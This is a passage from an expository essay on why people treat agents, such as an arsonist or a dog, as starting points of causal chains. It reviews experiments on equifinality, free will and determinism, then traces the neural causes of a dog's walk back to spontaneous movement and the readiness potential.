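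Equifinality, the ability to reach the same end by different means, makes many earlier details unimportant. Suppose an arsonist has matches, a lighter and a flare, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, and tries them in turn until one works. All three fail 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so he succeeds 97.3 per cent of the time. Without the matches, he still succeeds 91 per cent of the time. A fire started by the sun has no such alternative means. If it needs glass at the right angle, a clear sky and dry grass, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being there, all three occur together about 34 per cent of the time, and there is no fire if any one is missing.

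An explanation of the sun's fire therefore has to mention the glass, the sky and the grass. Where the arsonist got his matches hardly matters, because without them he would have used something else. Equifinality also fits Hilton and colleagues' result about sufficiency, since a cause that adjusts to obstacles will produce its effect in many different circumstances. It may also have a counterpart in infancy, since the infants in Csibra's experiments expected a direct route only from a box that had varied its path.

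According to Lombrozo (2010), philosophers and psychologists distinguish explanations that cite goals from explanations that cite mechanisms, but theories of causation have usually rested on a single idea, either that an effect depends on its cause or that something physical connects the two. She found that when people thought of events in terms of goals, they judged causes mainly by dependence and gave little weight to physical connection. This would be expected if people think an agent would have found another physical route to the goal.

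Some causes before the agent still matter despite equifinality. If the worker wanted revenge because the landowner had sacked him, there would have been no fire without the sacking, however many matches he owned. Heider's idea explains why people ignore the agent's means, but not why they would ignore the source of the goal. Equifinality also applies to things that hardly anyone treats as starting a causal chain, such as a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees in all sorts of weather by varying how long the heating runs.

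### Whether people mistake their own surprise for a property of the agent

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain's learning produces everyday intuitions, assumes that the brain constantly tries to predict what will happen next. He compares three things it might try to predict. Someone who handles a rock soon learns what it will do. Nobody can predict the specks on an untuned television, but they don't matter, so people stop paying attention to them. A live mouse is hard to ignore, and the details of its movements keep surprising people however long they watch it.

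Byrnes then proposes that people treat this surprise as a property of the mouse. He thinks people do this with other reactions too, as when someone who laughs at a joke calls it funny. The unpredictability seems to be in the mouse, and Byrnes calls it "vitalistic force". In his view, nothing in the mouse corresponds to this impression, which comes only from how the observer's brain represents the mouse.

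Some surprising things don't give people this impression. When a complicated clock does something unexpected, its owner puts this down to not knowing how the gears fit together, and assumes that a clockmaker would have seen it coming. Byrnes argues that the mouse, by contrast, seems to her unpredictable in itself. That would mean no earlier event could have settled what it would do, so there is little point in looking for one. His account would explain why people are reluctant to accept a mechanistic explanation as well as why they don't look for one, because the mouse cannot be both unpredictable in itself and the product of a mechanism. Whether people really believe that an action has no prior causes is a separate question.

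Byrnes also argues that people think something wants a result when they can't predict its movements in detail but can predict where the movements will lead. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't say exactly how the hand will travel to the cup, but is confident that the friend will drink the coffee. This account covers the same facts as equifinality and adds a claim about why people see such behavior as goal-directed. Byrnes supports the claim with examples and an argument about how learning works, rather than with an experiment on where people stop tracing causes.

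The explanations predict different stopping points in some simple cases. Suppose a startled horse kicks over a lamp and burns down a barn. The horse had no goal that involved the barn, and there would have been no fire if the lamp had stood a foot to the left. Equifinality gives people no reason to stop at the horse, so they should go on to ask what startled it. On Byrnes's account, the horse is a natural place to stop because it is alive and hard to predict. If people look for the biggest change in probability, they will stop at the kick, but they would also stop at a falling branch if that had knocked over the lamp.

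An old dog that goes to the kitchen at six every evening is a harder case for Byrnes. Its owner can predict the walk to the minute, but she still says that the dog went to the kitchen and doesn't look for a cause. Byrnes can reply that she can't predict each step or turn of the head. Testing this reply would require an animal or a robot whose every movement people had learned to predict. His account implies that they would stop treating it as a starting cause, even if it still got around obstacles to reach its goal.

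People may also stop at an agent because going further can make the explanation more complicated. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo) reports four experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, while the total number of causes mattered less. An explanation that ends with the arsonist has one unexplained cause, while one that goes back to his sacking, a bad night's sleep and a cruel uncle has three. But if a single earlier event explained everything he did, there would still be only one unexplained cause, and this preference would give no reason to stop at him.

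### When people look past the agent

People do look for causes further back than an agent when somebody else is controlling that agent, and the law recognises several such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is natural to say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused that person to act, but less natural to say so of someone who only gave advice or an opportunity. This agrees with Hart and Honoré, because a coerced person is not acting freely and a deceived person is not informed.

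Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) studied how much people blame someone who does wrong in a difficult situation that somebody else has created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the other person had intended the wrongful act than if the other person had created the same situation without intending that act. The wrongdoer faced the same pressure in both cases, but only in the first did the act carry out somebody else's plan.

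Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) tested which features of manipulation affect judgments of responsibility. Their first experiment confirmed that people hold manipulated agents less responsible, and six more separated the possible reasons. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the agent's mental states, as neuroscientists would if they controlled a man through a device in his brain. A liar, by contrast, has to work through what the man believes and wants. Murray and Lombrozo explain the result by what would have happened in other circumstances. One person's intentions can change how far an outcome depends on another person.

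Equifinality makes this easier to see. If the neuroscientists want a barn to burn and the man hesitates, they can adjust the device. The outcome therefore depends on their goal, and changes in his wishes make little difference, which makes him more like the arsonist's matches. The same explanation fits Phillips and Shaw's result, because someone who creates a situation without intending the act would not intervene if the act failed to happen. An explanation based only on changes in probability has more trouble with this result, because the situation can make the act equally likely whether or not anyone intended it.

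In these cases people trace the cause past one agent to another, so they still stop at an agent. These cases are therefore little evidence of whether people would also look past the man if the cause were purely physical, such as a tumour that changed his behaviour.

### Who seems active

So far the agent has been the person whose act comes first, but an agent can also be responding to an earlier cause. *Agents and causes*, by Mayrhofer and Waldmann, gives the example of a pedestrian who stops at a red light. Changing the light changes what she does, but stopping her doesn't change the light, so the light is the cause and her stopping is the effect. Yet most people would call her the agent, because she sees the light and decides to stop. The same applies to the dog and the rustling bag.

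To separate the roles in an experiment, Mayrhofer and Waldmann invented aliens who share thoughts of food. They told some participants that one alien, Gonz, could send its thoughts to another, Murks, and told others that Murks could read Gonz's thoughts. The thought passes from Gonz to Murks in both stories, and only which alien is active differs.

In both stories, participants thought that putting a thought into Gonz's head would affect Murks much more than the reverse, so the wording did not change their view of which thought depended on which. But it did affect whom they held responsible when Gonz thought of food and Murks did not. Of the 40 participants who had read that Gonz sends thoughts, 20 held Gonz more responsible for the failure, compared with 7 of the 40 who had read that Murks reads thoughts.

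A further experiment showed that this affects what people expect to happen next. Sixty students read about Gonz and three other aliens, and estimated how often the third would think of food when Gonz did. If Gonz is the only connection between the others, anyone who knows what Gonz is thinking should learn nothing more about the third alien from the other two, a rule statisticians call the Markov condition. Students who had read that the three aliens could read Gonz's thoughts roughly obeyed it. Those who had read that Gonz sent the thoughts violated it by lowering their estimates when the other two aliens did not think of food.

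Mayrhofer and Waldmann explain the difference with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. They add a hidden fault to the sender, with arrows to all three receivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gonz works properly 80 per cent of the time. Each alien has a 90 per cent chance of receiving the thought when Gonz is working and a 10 per cent chance when Gonz is faulty. Before anyone knows the other aliens' results, the third has a 74 per cent chance of receiving it (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the first two receive nothing, Gonz is probably faulty, and the third's chance falls to about 14 per cent. If the aliens are instead readers, each with its own independent faults, two failures leave the third's chance at 74 per cent.

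People therefore look for the source of a failure in whoever they think of as active, even if that party comes later in the causal chain. But the effect on their expectations depends on one sender having several receivers. In a simple chain, where each alien passes the thought to the next, a fault in one alien affects only its own link. The model therefore predicts that people will have the same expectations about the last link whether the aliens send or read thoughts, even though they may look for the fault in a different alien.

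### Whether seeming alive is enough

In most of the experiments with stories, the person and the physical cause differ in several ways at once. Unlike lightning, an arsonist is alive, has a goal, breaks a rule and could have done otherwise. In *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*, Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips used animated balls to find out what being alive contributes by itself.

In their first experiment, 105 adults watched videos in which one ball hit another on a billiard table, and the second ball went into a pocket or missed. In half of the videos, the first ball rolled as physics predicts. In the other half, it followed a curved path, as if it were steering itself, but arrived at the same place with the same speed and direction. The second ball's path after the collision was the same in both versions, and so was the path it would have taken without the first ball. On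 average, viewers rated the steering ball 87 out of 100 for seeming alive and the rolling ball 34, yet they did not give the steering ball more credit for causing the result. Their causal ratings depended on whether the collision had changed what happened to the second ball, especially when it sent a ball into the pocket that would otherwise have missed.

In the second experiment, seeming alive was relevant to what might have happened otherwise. All 210 participants saw the same final video, in which one ball is already rolling towards a tower of blocks when a second ball hits it from behind, and the tower falls. Beforehand, half of them had seen the second ball chase and play with the first, and half had seen both balls just bounce around. Those who had seen the balls play agreed more that the tower would have stayed up without the second ball, giving an average rating of 51 out of 100,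 compared with 30 in the other group. They also rated the second ball as more of a cause, and much of this increase was statistically linked to their judgment about the tower.

Taken literally, the viewers' judgment about the tower was wrong, because the first ball would have knocked it down even without the second. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that viewers were thinking of what a living ball could have done, such as pushing the other ball out of the way, but did not ask them about this directly. The same viewers gave both ratings, so the analysis cannot show that the judgment about the tower came first.

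A third experiment gives some evidence that surprise alone does not raise causal ratings. Viewers saw a green ball build the tower while a pink ball stood by. Some read that the pink ball's job was to protect the tower, then saw it help knock the tower down. Others read that the green ball wanted to protect its own tower, then saw it help knock the tower down. A separate group of participants found both movements about equally unexpected, with ratings of 78 and 71, compared with 30 when the balls seemed lifeless. But viewers gave the pink ball a higher causal rating than a lifeless ball, and the green ball about the same rating as a lifeless one, perhaps because they thought the green ball had failed to stop the accident rather than meant to cause it.

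If surprise alone made something seem more of a cause, the builder's rating should have risen too. Byrnes could answer that he means the steady unpredictability of living things rather than one unexpected move. The result fits Hart and Honoré better, because their principle requires the act to be deliberate.

In all three experiments, viewers rated how much a ball caused what happened after it moved. They did not judge whether anything had caused the ball itself to move. Being alive might add nothing to a ball's causal rating but could still affect whether viewers think something caused it to move.

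## Whether people believe that actions have no prior causes

Someone who never asks what made a dog get up may still believe that something did. Experiments on arsonists and colliding balls don't show whether people believe this, because they record which event people pick as the cause, not what people think came before it. Researchers who have asked more directly disagree, and Turri's *Exceptionalist Naturalism* describes both sides. The psychologist Paul Bloom wrote in 2012 that common sense places us "outside of the material world", and Joshua Knobe has argued that on the ordinary view, earlier events do not cause human actions. By contrast, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias thinks the ordinary view of action could fit quite comfortably with a scientific one.

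Most of the experiments concern determinism, the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature make every event inevitable. If determinism is true, the dog was bound to get up once everything up to the rustle of the bag had happened.

Someone can reject determinism and still believe that actions have prior causes. A wet road can cause a skid without making it inevitable. In the same way, the rustle might have caused the dog to get up even though the dog could have stayed on the rug.

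Survey answers about determinism can also reflect a misunderstanding. If determinism is true, a man may still order chips for lunch because he wants them, but earlier events made him want them. People who read that his choice "had to happen" may instead think of fate, and suppose that he would have ended up with chips whatever he wanted. Other people understand determinism but don't believe it, and answer about the world as they think it is.

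### Which universe is ours

In 2004 Shaun Nichols told children and adults about moral choices, such as a girl stealing a candy bar, and physical events, such as a pot of water coming to the boil. He asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world was the same right up until it happened. *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) reports that both children and adults were more likely to say that the physical events had to happen than that the moral choices did. Six-year-olds also said that a person could have done otherwise, but not that an object could.

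Nichols thought this fitted best with agent causation, the view that the girl herself causes the theft. *Are the folk agent-causationists?* argues that his data do not support that conclusion. A child who says the girl could have left the candy bar alone may still think that hunger caused her to take it, but that she could have resisted. Nahmias (2006) adds that people's judgments about what is possible are hard to probe. "She could have left it" might mean only that she would have left it if she had been less hungry, which a determinist can accept. Nichols's wording should rule this reading out, but a six-year-old may not be able to imagine everything else, including the girl's hunger, staying the same.

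Nichols and Knobe asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to compare two universes. In Universe A, everything is "completely caused by whatever happened before it", so when John decides to have French fries at lunch, that decision had to happen. Universe B is the same except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but she could have decided on something else even if everything up to that moment had been the same. Over 90 per cent of the students said that Universe B was more like ours. Hagop Sarkissian and others later found that most participants in India, Hong Kong and Colombia also chose Universe B.

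This is weaker evidence that people exempt decisions from prior causes than it looks, because the description of Universe B rules out only that earlier events *completely* cause a decision. A student who thought hunger was most of the reason for Mary's lunch could still choose Universe B. Turri points out that people who assume our universe is not deterministic would prefer B for that reason alone, whatever they think causes actions.

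The phrase "had to happen" might also have discouraged people from picking Universe A by suggesting fate. Knobe and Nichols reply in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self* that people respond the same way when experimenters remove such language. But those responses are about moral responsibility in Universe A, and people might pick a universe for other reasons.

Answers about responsibility also depend on how the question is asked. When Nichols and Knobe asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of the students said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said that he was fully responsible. In a follow-up, 19 people were told that these answers conflict and had to choose between them. Ten kept the general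 principle and nine kept the judgment that Bill was responsible. The general view had so little influence on judgments about Bill that it may also tell us little about how people would explain what a dog does. *Folk intuitions on free will* (2006) likewise reports that people treat agency as determined in some contexts and undetermined in others.

### Caused, but not settled in advance

Turri asked separately about the two ideas that the universe question combines: whether an agent could still do something else, and whether anything caused what it did. His participants were US adults recruited online. In the first of his seven experiments, 160 of them read that a person or a computer was about to bet on a horse or give to a charity. They also read that everything in the causal history of the physical world was "leading inevitably to one conclusion", such as a bet on the horse Pepper Run.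 They then rated their agreement that the person or computer could still choose differently, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The median answer was 5 for the person and 2 for the computer.

Perhaps participants didn't believe that the bet was inevitable. On average they put its probability at 86 per cent, and no lower for the person than for the computer. Turri replies that even those who answered 100 per cent rated the person and the computer differently. But the difference was small, with a median of 2 for the person and 1 for the computer. People who fully accepted the story typically denied that the man could still bet on another horse. In the second experiment, which asked whether he *could have* bet differently, the corresponding medians were 4, the middle of the scale, and 1. So people seem to treat the man differently, but the more confident claim that he can defy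 the inevitable comes largely from those who doubted that the bet was inevitable.

Two of the experiments included animals, which is rare in this research. In one, 240 people read about a person, a raccoon or a tennis ball on a narrow window ledge. They were told that it would fall and that this was "the causally determined outcome", and they rated how much they agreed that it could still avoid falling. The median rating was 5 for the person, 5 for the raccoon and 2 for the ball. Among those who strongly agreed that the fall was determined, the raccoon's median dropped to 2, the same as the ball's, although the raccoon's ratings as a whole were still reliably higher than the ball's.

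The other experiment had 720 participants and nine kinds of thing. Two lights go on, and the physics of information processing guarantees that the thing will turn towards the light on its left. People rated whether it "can still turn toward the right instead". The averages were:

| What was about to turn | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 |
| Dolphin | 4.72 |
| Crow | 4.43 |
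| Cat | 4.27 |
| Frog | 4.20 |
| Grasshopper | 3.89 |
| Solar panel | 3.13 |
| Plant | 3.10 |
| Robot | 2.76 |

The cat is probably the closest item to a dog, and its average is only just above the middle of the scale, with answers spread widely on both sides. The robot came last. Hobbs and Gordon count robots as agents, so if they are right about how people talk, people can call something an agent without thinking it could do anything other than what its causes lead it to do.

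Turri then had 81 people read about the inevitable bet or donation, told them that the man had gone through with it, and asked them to rate ten possible causes. For the bet, they gave high ratings to his belief that the horse had a good chance (6.15), his wish to win money (6.38) and activity in the part of his brain associated with decisions (5.75). They gave low ratings to his breakfast (2.60), his sleep the night before (3.27) and how the universe had evolved since its beginning (2.45), although they had just read that everything in the causal history of the world led to the bet.

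These answers count against the idea that people think actions have no causes at all. But the causes with the highest ratings were all inside the man, so someone who thought the causal chain began in him could have given the same ratings. His upbringing is a better test because much of it came from other people. Its average rating was 5.22 as a cause of the donation but only 3.50 as a cause of the bet.

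The last experiment supplies a clear outside cause. Bradley, who bets on horses for a living, learns from a news report that a horse called Pepper Run has strained a muscle, and bets that it will lose. In another version, a computer takes Bradley's place. Turri asked 101 people to choose whether the report "caused" the bet or "explains why" it happened. They chose "caused" 78 per cent of the time for Bradley and 68 per cent for the computer, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people were therefore willing to say that something "caused" a human action, even when they could have chosen the other phrase, though they may have been using the word loosely to mean that the report gave Bradley a reason.

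Turri also tested whether the same people hold both views. Eighty participants rated the causes of a bet by a man or a computer and then said whether the bettor could have chosen another horse. They again named the man's wishes and brain activity as causes, and their median agreement that he could have bet differently was 6, against 3 for the computer. Turri calls this combination exceptionalist naturalism because people place human action among ordinary causes and effects but think humans can resist causes in ways that objects cannot.

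### Acting against the flow

People's answers may depend as much on which action they are asked about as on which agent. Bear and Knobe (2015), in *What Do People Find Incompatible With Causal Determinism?*, asked what people could do in Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything. In their first experiment, each of 450 adults rated one statement, such as "In Universe A, people can fall in love," on a scale from 1 to 7.

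A determinist would agree with nearly all these statements, since determinism concerns how actions come about and does not rule out familiar ones. Participants were more selective. Their ratings averaged 6.13 for riding bicycles and 6.06 for falling in love, but 2.86 for having the willpower to resist a steak and 2.93 for suddenly changing one's mind.

Bear and Knobe had other groups rate the same behaviours in various ways, to find out what the "impossible" ones had in common. Unpredictability did not set them apart, since people rated falling in love as fairly unpredictable but quite possible in Universe A. This is some evidence against Byrnes's suggestion that an animal's unpredictability makes it seem as if no earlier event could have settled what it does, though ratings of human behaviours do not test how people see a mouse. Reasoning did not set them apart either. In the second experiment,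 impulsively shoplifting got almost the same low rating (2.73) as resisting the steak (2.64), while solving a complicated maths problem got 5.27.

The best predictor was whether people saw the behaviour as actively working against the forces in one's mind and surroundings or passively going along with them. Continuing to use heroin despite efforts to stop averaged 5.93, and skipping a party to study for an exam averaged 3.13. According to an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the thinking is that people can break from the course of events through willpower or by acting on impulse, but nobody has an opportunity to work against earlier events if those events fully cause everything.

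Across 54 behaviours, those that seemed more active tended to seem less possible in Universe A, but only moderately so. The correlation was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Only about 15 people rated each behaviour, so the average for a single behaviour can vary a lot. Unexpectedly leaving a spouse for a new love interest averaged 3.69 in one experiment and 5.75 in the next. The averages for the steak varied less, at 2.86, 2.64 and 2.46.

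All the behaviours were human, but a few resemble what a dog does. Walking to the kitchen resembles driving to the grocery store because you want to go there, which averaged 5.00. Shivering resembles letting go of a hot stove by reflex, which averaged 5.50. If people judge dogs as they judge people, they should think that a dog could do both in a universe where earlier events determine everything. They would be more likely to doubt that a dog in that universe could leave a sausage alone because its owner told it to, or bolt for no apparent reason. The wording might matter too, since "Decide to take the train instead of the bus" averaged only 3.71. People might react differently if they heard that the dog had decided on the kitchen instead of the garden.

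Yet people do seem to treat walking and shivering differently. An owner who sees her dog shiver will probably wonder whether it is cold or ill, but she may not wonder why it went to the kitchen. If she thinks that both could happen in Universe A, she treats them differently because she stops asking about causes sooner for the walk, not because she believes the walk has no prior causes. She can also think, like many of Turri's participants, that the dog could have stayed on the rug, as long as she believes that our universe is not Universe A.

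### When the brain seems to do the deciding

Nahmias has a different explanation for people's resistance to determinism, which is that they may think it means the causes of an action bypass the person. Knobe and Nichols illustrate this with a man called John, whose brain states turn out to determine everything he does. People may think that only John's brain decides, and not John himself. They might accept that his actions have causes as long as the causes worked through him.

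In 2007 Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran compared people's responses to psychological and neural descriptions of the same determined decision. If people object to prior causes as such, it should not matter whether the causes are a person's thoughts and wishes or the activity of nerve cells. If they fear that the brain takes over from the person, the neural description should trouble them more. Knobe and Nichols think the evidence Nahmias and his colleagues have gathered supports the second idea. But they also mention a 2010 study by Pacer, who explained an action by a long chain of cognitive processes, each completely causing the next, and found the usual reluctance to hold the agent responsible. So psychological language does not always reassure people. Knobe and Nichols suspect that this reluctance comes from how people ordinarily think of the self, and that clearing up a confusion about determinism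 would not remove it.

Nahmias and two other colleagues published a further test in 2014. Participants read about a future in which neuroscientists use brain scans to predict every decision with complete accuracy, including how a woman called Jill will vote. According to Turri, the vast majority agreed that Jill caused her vote, and only a small minority agreed that her reasons had no effect. These people seem to have accepted a neural account of her vote without thinking that her brain caused it instead of her.

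Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that readers had changed the story in their minds. They gave it to a new group with more questions and kept the answers of 102 people. Of those who read about the prediction, 94 per cent said that Jill chose freely. But 69 per cent of these also said that she could have voted for someone else *after* the brain activity that supposedly settled her vote, and 84 per cent that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. In a second version, the neuroscientists altered Jill's brain to make her vote as they wanted. Everyone who read this version denied that she chose freely, and only 12 per cent gave the first of those two answers and 21 per cent the second.

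Most of the people who called Jill free had therefore assumed that she might not act as predicted, even though the story was still on the screen in front of them. This weakens Nahmias's case, because their answers don't show that they think someone can be free when her actions are perfectly predicted.

The effect was less clear when the choice was trivial. In another experiment, 119 people answered questions about Jill, who pushed a button with her left hand. Again nearly everyone who read about the prediction said she chose freely, but only 24 per cent of these said she could have used her right hand after the brain activity occurred. Yet 62 per cent said she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her choice. The awareness came after the brain activity, so some of them were probably not keeping track of the order of events.

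Rose and colleagues asked 68 people whether someone with "the exact same brain activity as Jill" could still decide to use the right hand. They wanted to rule out the possibility that people meant only that Jill could have chosen differently if her brain had been in a different state. Agreement averaged 5.23 out of 7 when the scientists had only predicted her choice, and 3.12 when they had interfered. This is their best evidence, because the question holds brain activity fixed and asks only whether the decision could still differ.

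Their last experiment is harder to interpret. They asked 105 people to imagine the universe recreated as it was just before Jill chose, and to estimate the chance that she would use her other hand this time. After the prediction story, 69 per cent gave a figure other than 0 or 100, which suggests that they thought the outcome was open. But 48 per cent of those who had read that the scientists controlled her brain also gave such a figure. These people may have thought that the scientists would pick the other hand the second time.

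*Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* suggests that people edit the story because most of them start out assuming that determinism is false, so a story that requires it strikes them as implausible or even impossible. Their edits are still evidence of what they believe. They put the possibility of choosing differently back into Jill's story, and to do that they did not have to suppose that her choice had no prior causes.

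The studies suggest that people believe human actions have prior causes, some of them outside the person, and that many also think those causes leave more than one action possible. Hobbs and Gordon called the everyday view of agents inaccurate because events in the dog's brain caused it to walk. Most people in these experiments would probably accept that events in a person's brain cause the person's actions. If they are wrong, it is about whether earlier events determine what an agent does, and finding causes in the brain does not show that those causes made the action inevitable.

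There is much less evidence about the dog itself. Turri's participants judged whether a raccoon could avoid falling and whether a cat could turn the other way, but nobody asked them whether a flash of light or activity in the cat's brain had caused it to turn.

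## What makes the dog walk, in mechanistic terms

Most people would agree that something in the dog's brain made it get up, but few could say what. Physiologists can describe much of the causal chain, although they learned a lot of it by studying cats, mice and fish. The chain is easiest to follow backwards from the legs.

### From the legs back to the ear

A leg bends or straightens because muscle fibres in it shorten. Each fibre shortens when a motor neuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to the muscle, releases a chemical onto it. Calcium then flows out of stores inside the fibre and allows two sets of protein filaments to slide past each other. The energy comes from ATP, a molecule the fibre makes using sugar and fat. Muscles work this way in all mammals, so this step is as well established for dogs as for any other animal.

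Walking takes dozens of muscles contracting in the right order, and much of that order comes from central pattern generators, which are networks of nerve cells in the spinal cord. According to *Microelectrode arrays in combination with in vitro models of spinal cord injury*, these networks can organise the rhythm of walking without input from the brain or the senses. In an intact animal, signals from the legs also adjust the rhythm.

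Some of the evidence for this part of the explanation comes from dogs. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Sherrington saw dogs and cats make stepping movements after he cut their spinal cords. *Ambulation in Dogs With Absent Pain Perception* concerns dogs that walk after a spinal injury has left them unable to feel pain below it. Their walking suggests that the spinal cord can produce stepping without the brain, but a few nerve fibres from the brain could survive an injury that abolishes pain.

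Signals from the brainstem, which joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain, normally start the spinal networks. According to *Serotonergic Modulation of Locomotor Activity From Basal Vertebrates to Mammals*, reticulospinal neurons carry these signals, including commands to start, stop and steer. These neurons receive signals from the mesencephalic locomotor region, a patch of the midbrain that controls when an animal starts moving and how fast it goes. Experimenters first found this region in cats, which walked when it was stimulated with a weak electric current. Noga and Whelan (2022), in *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region*, report that researchers have since found similar regions in lampreys, skates, rodents, pigs, monkeys and humans. The region also prepares the heart and lungs for exercise.

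Dogs are missing from that list, but *Preclinical evidence supporting the clinical development of central pattern generator-modulating therapies* reports that the region has been found in every vertebrate species tested, so dogs almost certainly have it. The finer detail is less certain. *Brainstem neural mechanisms controlling locomotion with special reference to basal vertebrates* (Lacroix-Ouellette and Dubuc, 2023) explains that the mammalian nervous system was too complex for researchers to work out what individual cells were doing, so they turned to lampreys, frog embryos and zebrafish. Because none of these animals walks, they are a better guide to how a command to move travels through a dog's brainstem than to how its spinal cord turns the command into steps.

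The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, also keep the dog from walking all the time by steadily inhibiting the midbrain region. When other cells in the basal ganglia briefly silence the inhibiting cells, the midbrain region becomes active, much as a car on a slope rolls when the driver releases the brake. According to a widely held theory, possible actions compete, and the basal ganglia release one in this way while holding back the rest. In 2010 Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used light to switch on particular cells in the basal ganglia of mice. Activating one set of cells made the mice move about more, and activating another made them freeze. This is good evidence that the basal ganglia can start and stop walking in a mouse, but it doesn't by itself show that they select between the rug and the kitchen in a dog.

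The rustle of the bag affects this competition through the ear and the hearing areas of the brain, as the smell of food can through the nose. Neither would have much effect without memory. In laboratory animals, a reward releases dopamine in the basal ganglia, which strengthens connections that were active just beforehand. A dog that has often had a biscuit after a rustle has probably learned to connect the sound with the kitchen in this way. Hunger adds to the effect. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson activated a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began eating within minutes. Arousal matters too, because a dozing dog has to wake up before it can walk. Owners can see that food, sleep and past biscuits affect a dog's behaviour, but physiologists infer the route from hunger to the legs mostly from rodents.

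### Why the walk looks uncaused

None of these steps is a first cause. Even the basal ganglia release the command to walk because of a sound, an empty stomach and biscuits the dog ate months ago. A physiologist who stops tracing causes at the basal ganglia does so for convenience.

The walk still looks as if it began with the dog, partly because the dog supplies nearly all the energy. A billiard ball gets all its motion from the blow that sets it rolling, whereas the rustle supplies almost none of the energy for the walk. A quiet rustle of 40 decibels delivers about a hundred-millionth of a watt per square metre. A dog's ear with an opening of 20 square centimetres would collect about a hundred-billionth of a joule from it in half a second. A 20-kilogram dog that raises its body by 20 centimetres does about 40 joules of work, some four trillion times as much. On Leslie's account, infants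 attribute an inner source of energy to a self-propelled box. They would be right to attribute one to a dog, although the dog got that energy from food.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, describe how living things can respond to their surroundings without being controlled by them. When a molecule outside a cell binds to a receptor on its surface, the part of the receptor inside the cell also changes shape. The molecule stays outside, and what happens next depends on the state of the cell. They think whole animals are similar, because a sound or a smell acts on a brain that is already active. In the brain-imaging research they cite, task-specific activity is typically only 1 to 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas.

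An onlooker also can't see most of the dog's history. Its training, last meal and bad night's sleep are over, and they affect the walk only through the present state of its brain and body. If two dogs on the same rug hear the same rustle and only one gets up, an onlooker may see nothing in the room that explains the difference.

Potter and Mitchell conclude that an animal's actions are "ultimately generated from *within*", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They cite central pattern generators. These produce their own rhythm, but a command from the brainstem normally starts it when a dog walks. Activity that arises inside the brain also has earlier causes, and some of these, far enough back, lie outside the animal.

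### Movement with no outside trigger

Sometimes a dog gets up when no bag has rustled and nothing else in the house has changed. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied this kind of movement in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a copper hook and hung it inside a lit drum, where it could beat its wings but not go anywhere. A meter recorded its attempts to turn. For one group of 13 flies, the drum was plain white and nothing a fly did changed what it saw. These flies still tried to turn sharply, repeatedly, during half-hour flights.

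If simple random noise in the fly's nervous system had caused the turns, the gaps between them would have followed a well-known statistical pattern, but long gaps were too common to fit it. A random process whose rate also varied at random could reproduce the mixture of long and short gaps, but not their order. Maye and colleagues compared each fly's sequence of gaps with shuffled versions of it and found structure in the original that shuffling destroyed. The length of a gap therefore seemed to depend partly on earlier turns.

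Further tests suggested that the turns came mainly from an unstable process that follows rules but magnifies small differences. One such process multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats these steps with the new number. The eighth result is about 0.448 if the starting number is 0.300, but about 0.719 if it is 0.301. Nothing in the process is random, yet a tiny error in measuring the starting number soon makes the results unpredictable.

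Maye and colleagues call the process in the fly's brain an "initiator". The state of such a process at any moment comes from its state just before, so each turn still has earlier causes inside the fly, even though the name could suggest a first cause. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later revisited this experiment and also described the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness.

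The experiment left some outside influences, such as sounds, uncontrolled, and an unstable process could magnify even a very faint disturbance. Maye and colleagues argue that any remaining changes in the surroundings were far smaller than anything known to make a fly turn. That makes it unlikely that each turn was a response to something outside, but a small outside influence could still have affected the timing.

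Crayfish are a little closer to the dog, because they walk. In 2010 Katsushi Kagaya and Masakazu Takahata recorded from nerve cells in crayfish and found some that became active more than a second before the animal started walking spontaneously. These cells stayed inactive when a mechanical stimulus made the crayfish walk, and other cells became active instead. If dogs are similar, a walk that follows a rustle and a spontaneous one could start in different parts of the brain and still look alike to the owner.

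*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) describes Murakami's recordings from rats, which suggest how early such a movement may begin. The rats could have a little water immediately or wait for a signal and get much more. Sometimes a rat began to wait and then gave up, though nothing had prompted it to move. One group of cells in a motor area of its brain became much more active in the last few hundred milliseconds before it moved. The activity of some other cells, mostly around the start of the trial or even before it, predicted how long the rat would wait. Bogler and colleagues suggest that this early activity may simply reflect how soon the rat expected the signal.

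### What the readiness potential shows

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found a similar build-up in people. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people moved whenever they chose, and averaged the recordings from many movements. The average showed a slow change in voltage that began a second or more before the movement. This change is called the readiness potential, and for decades most researchers assumed it showed the brain planning and preparing the movement.

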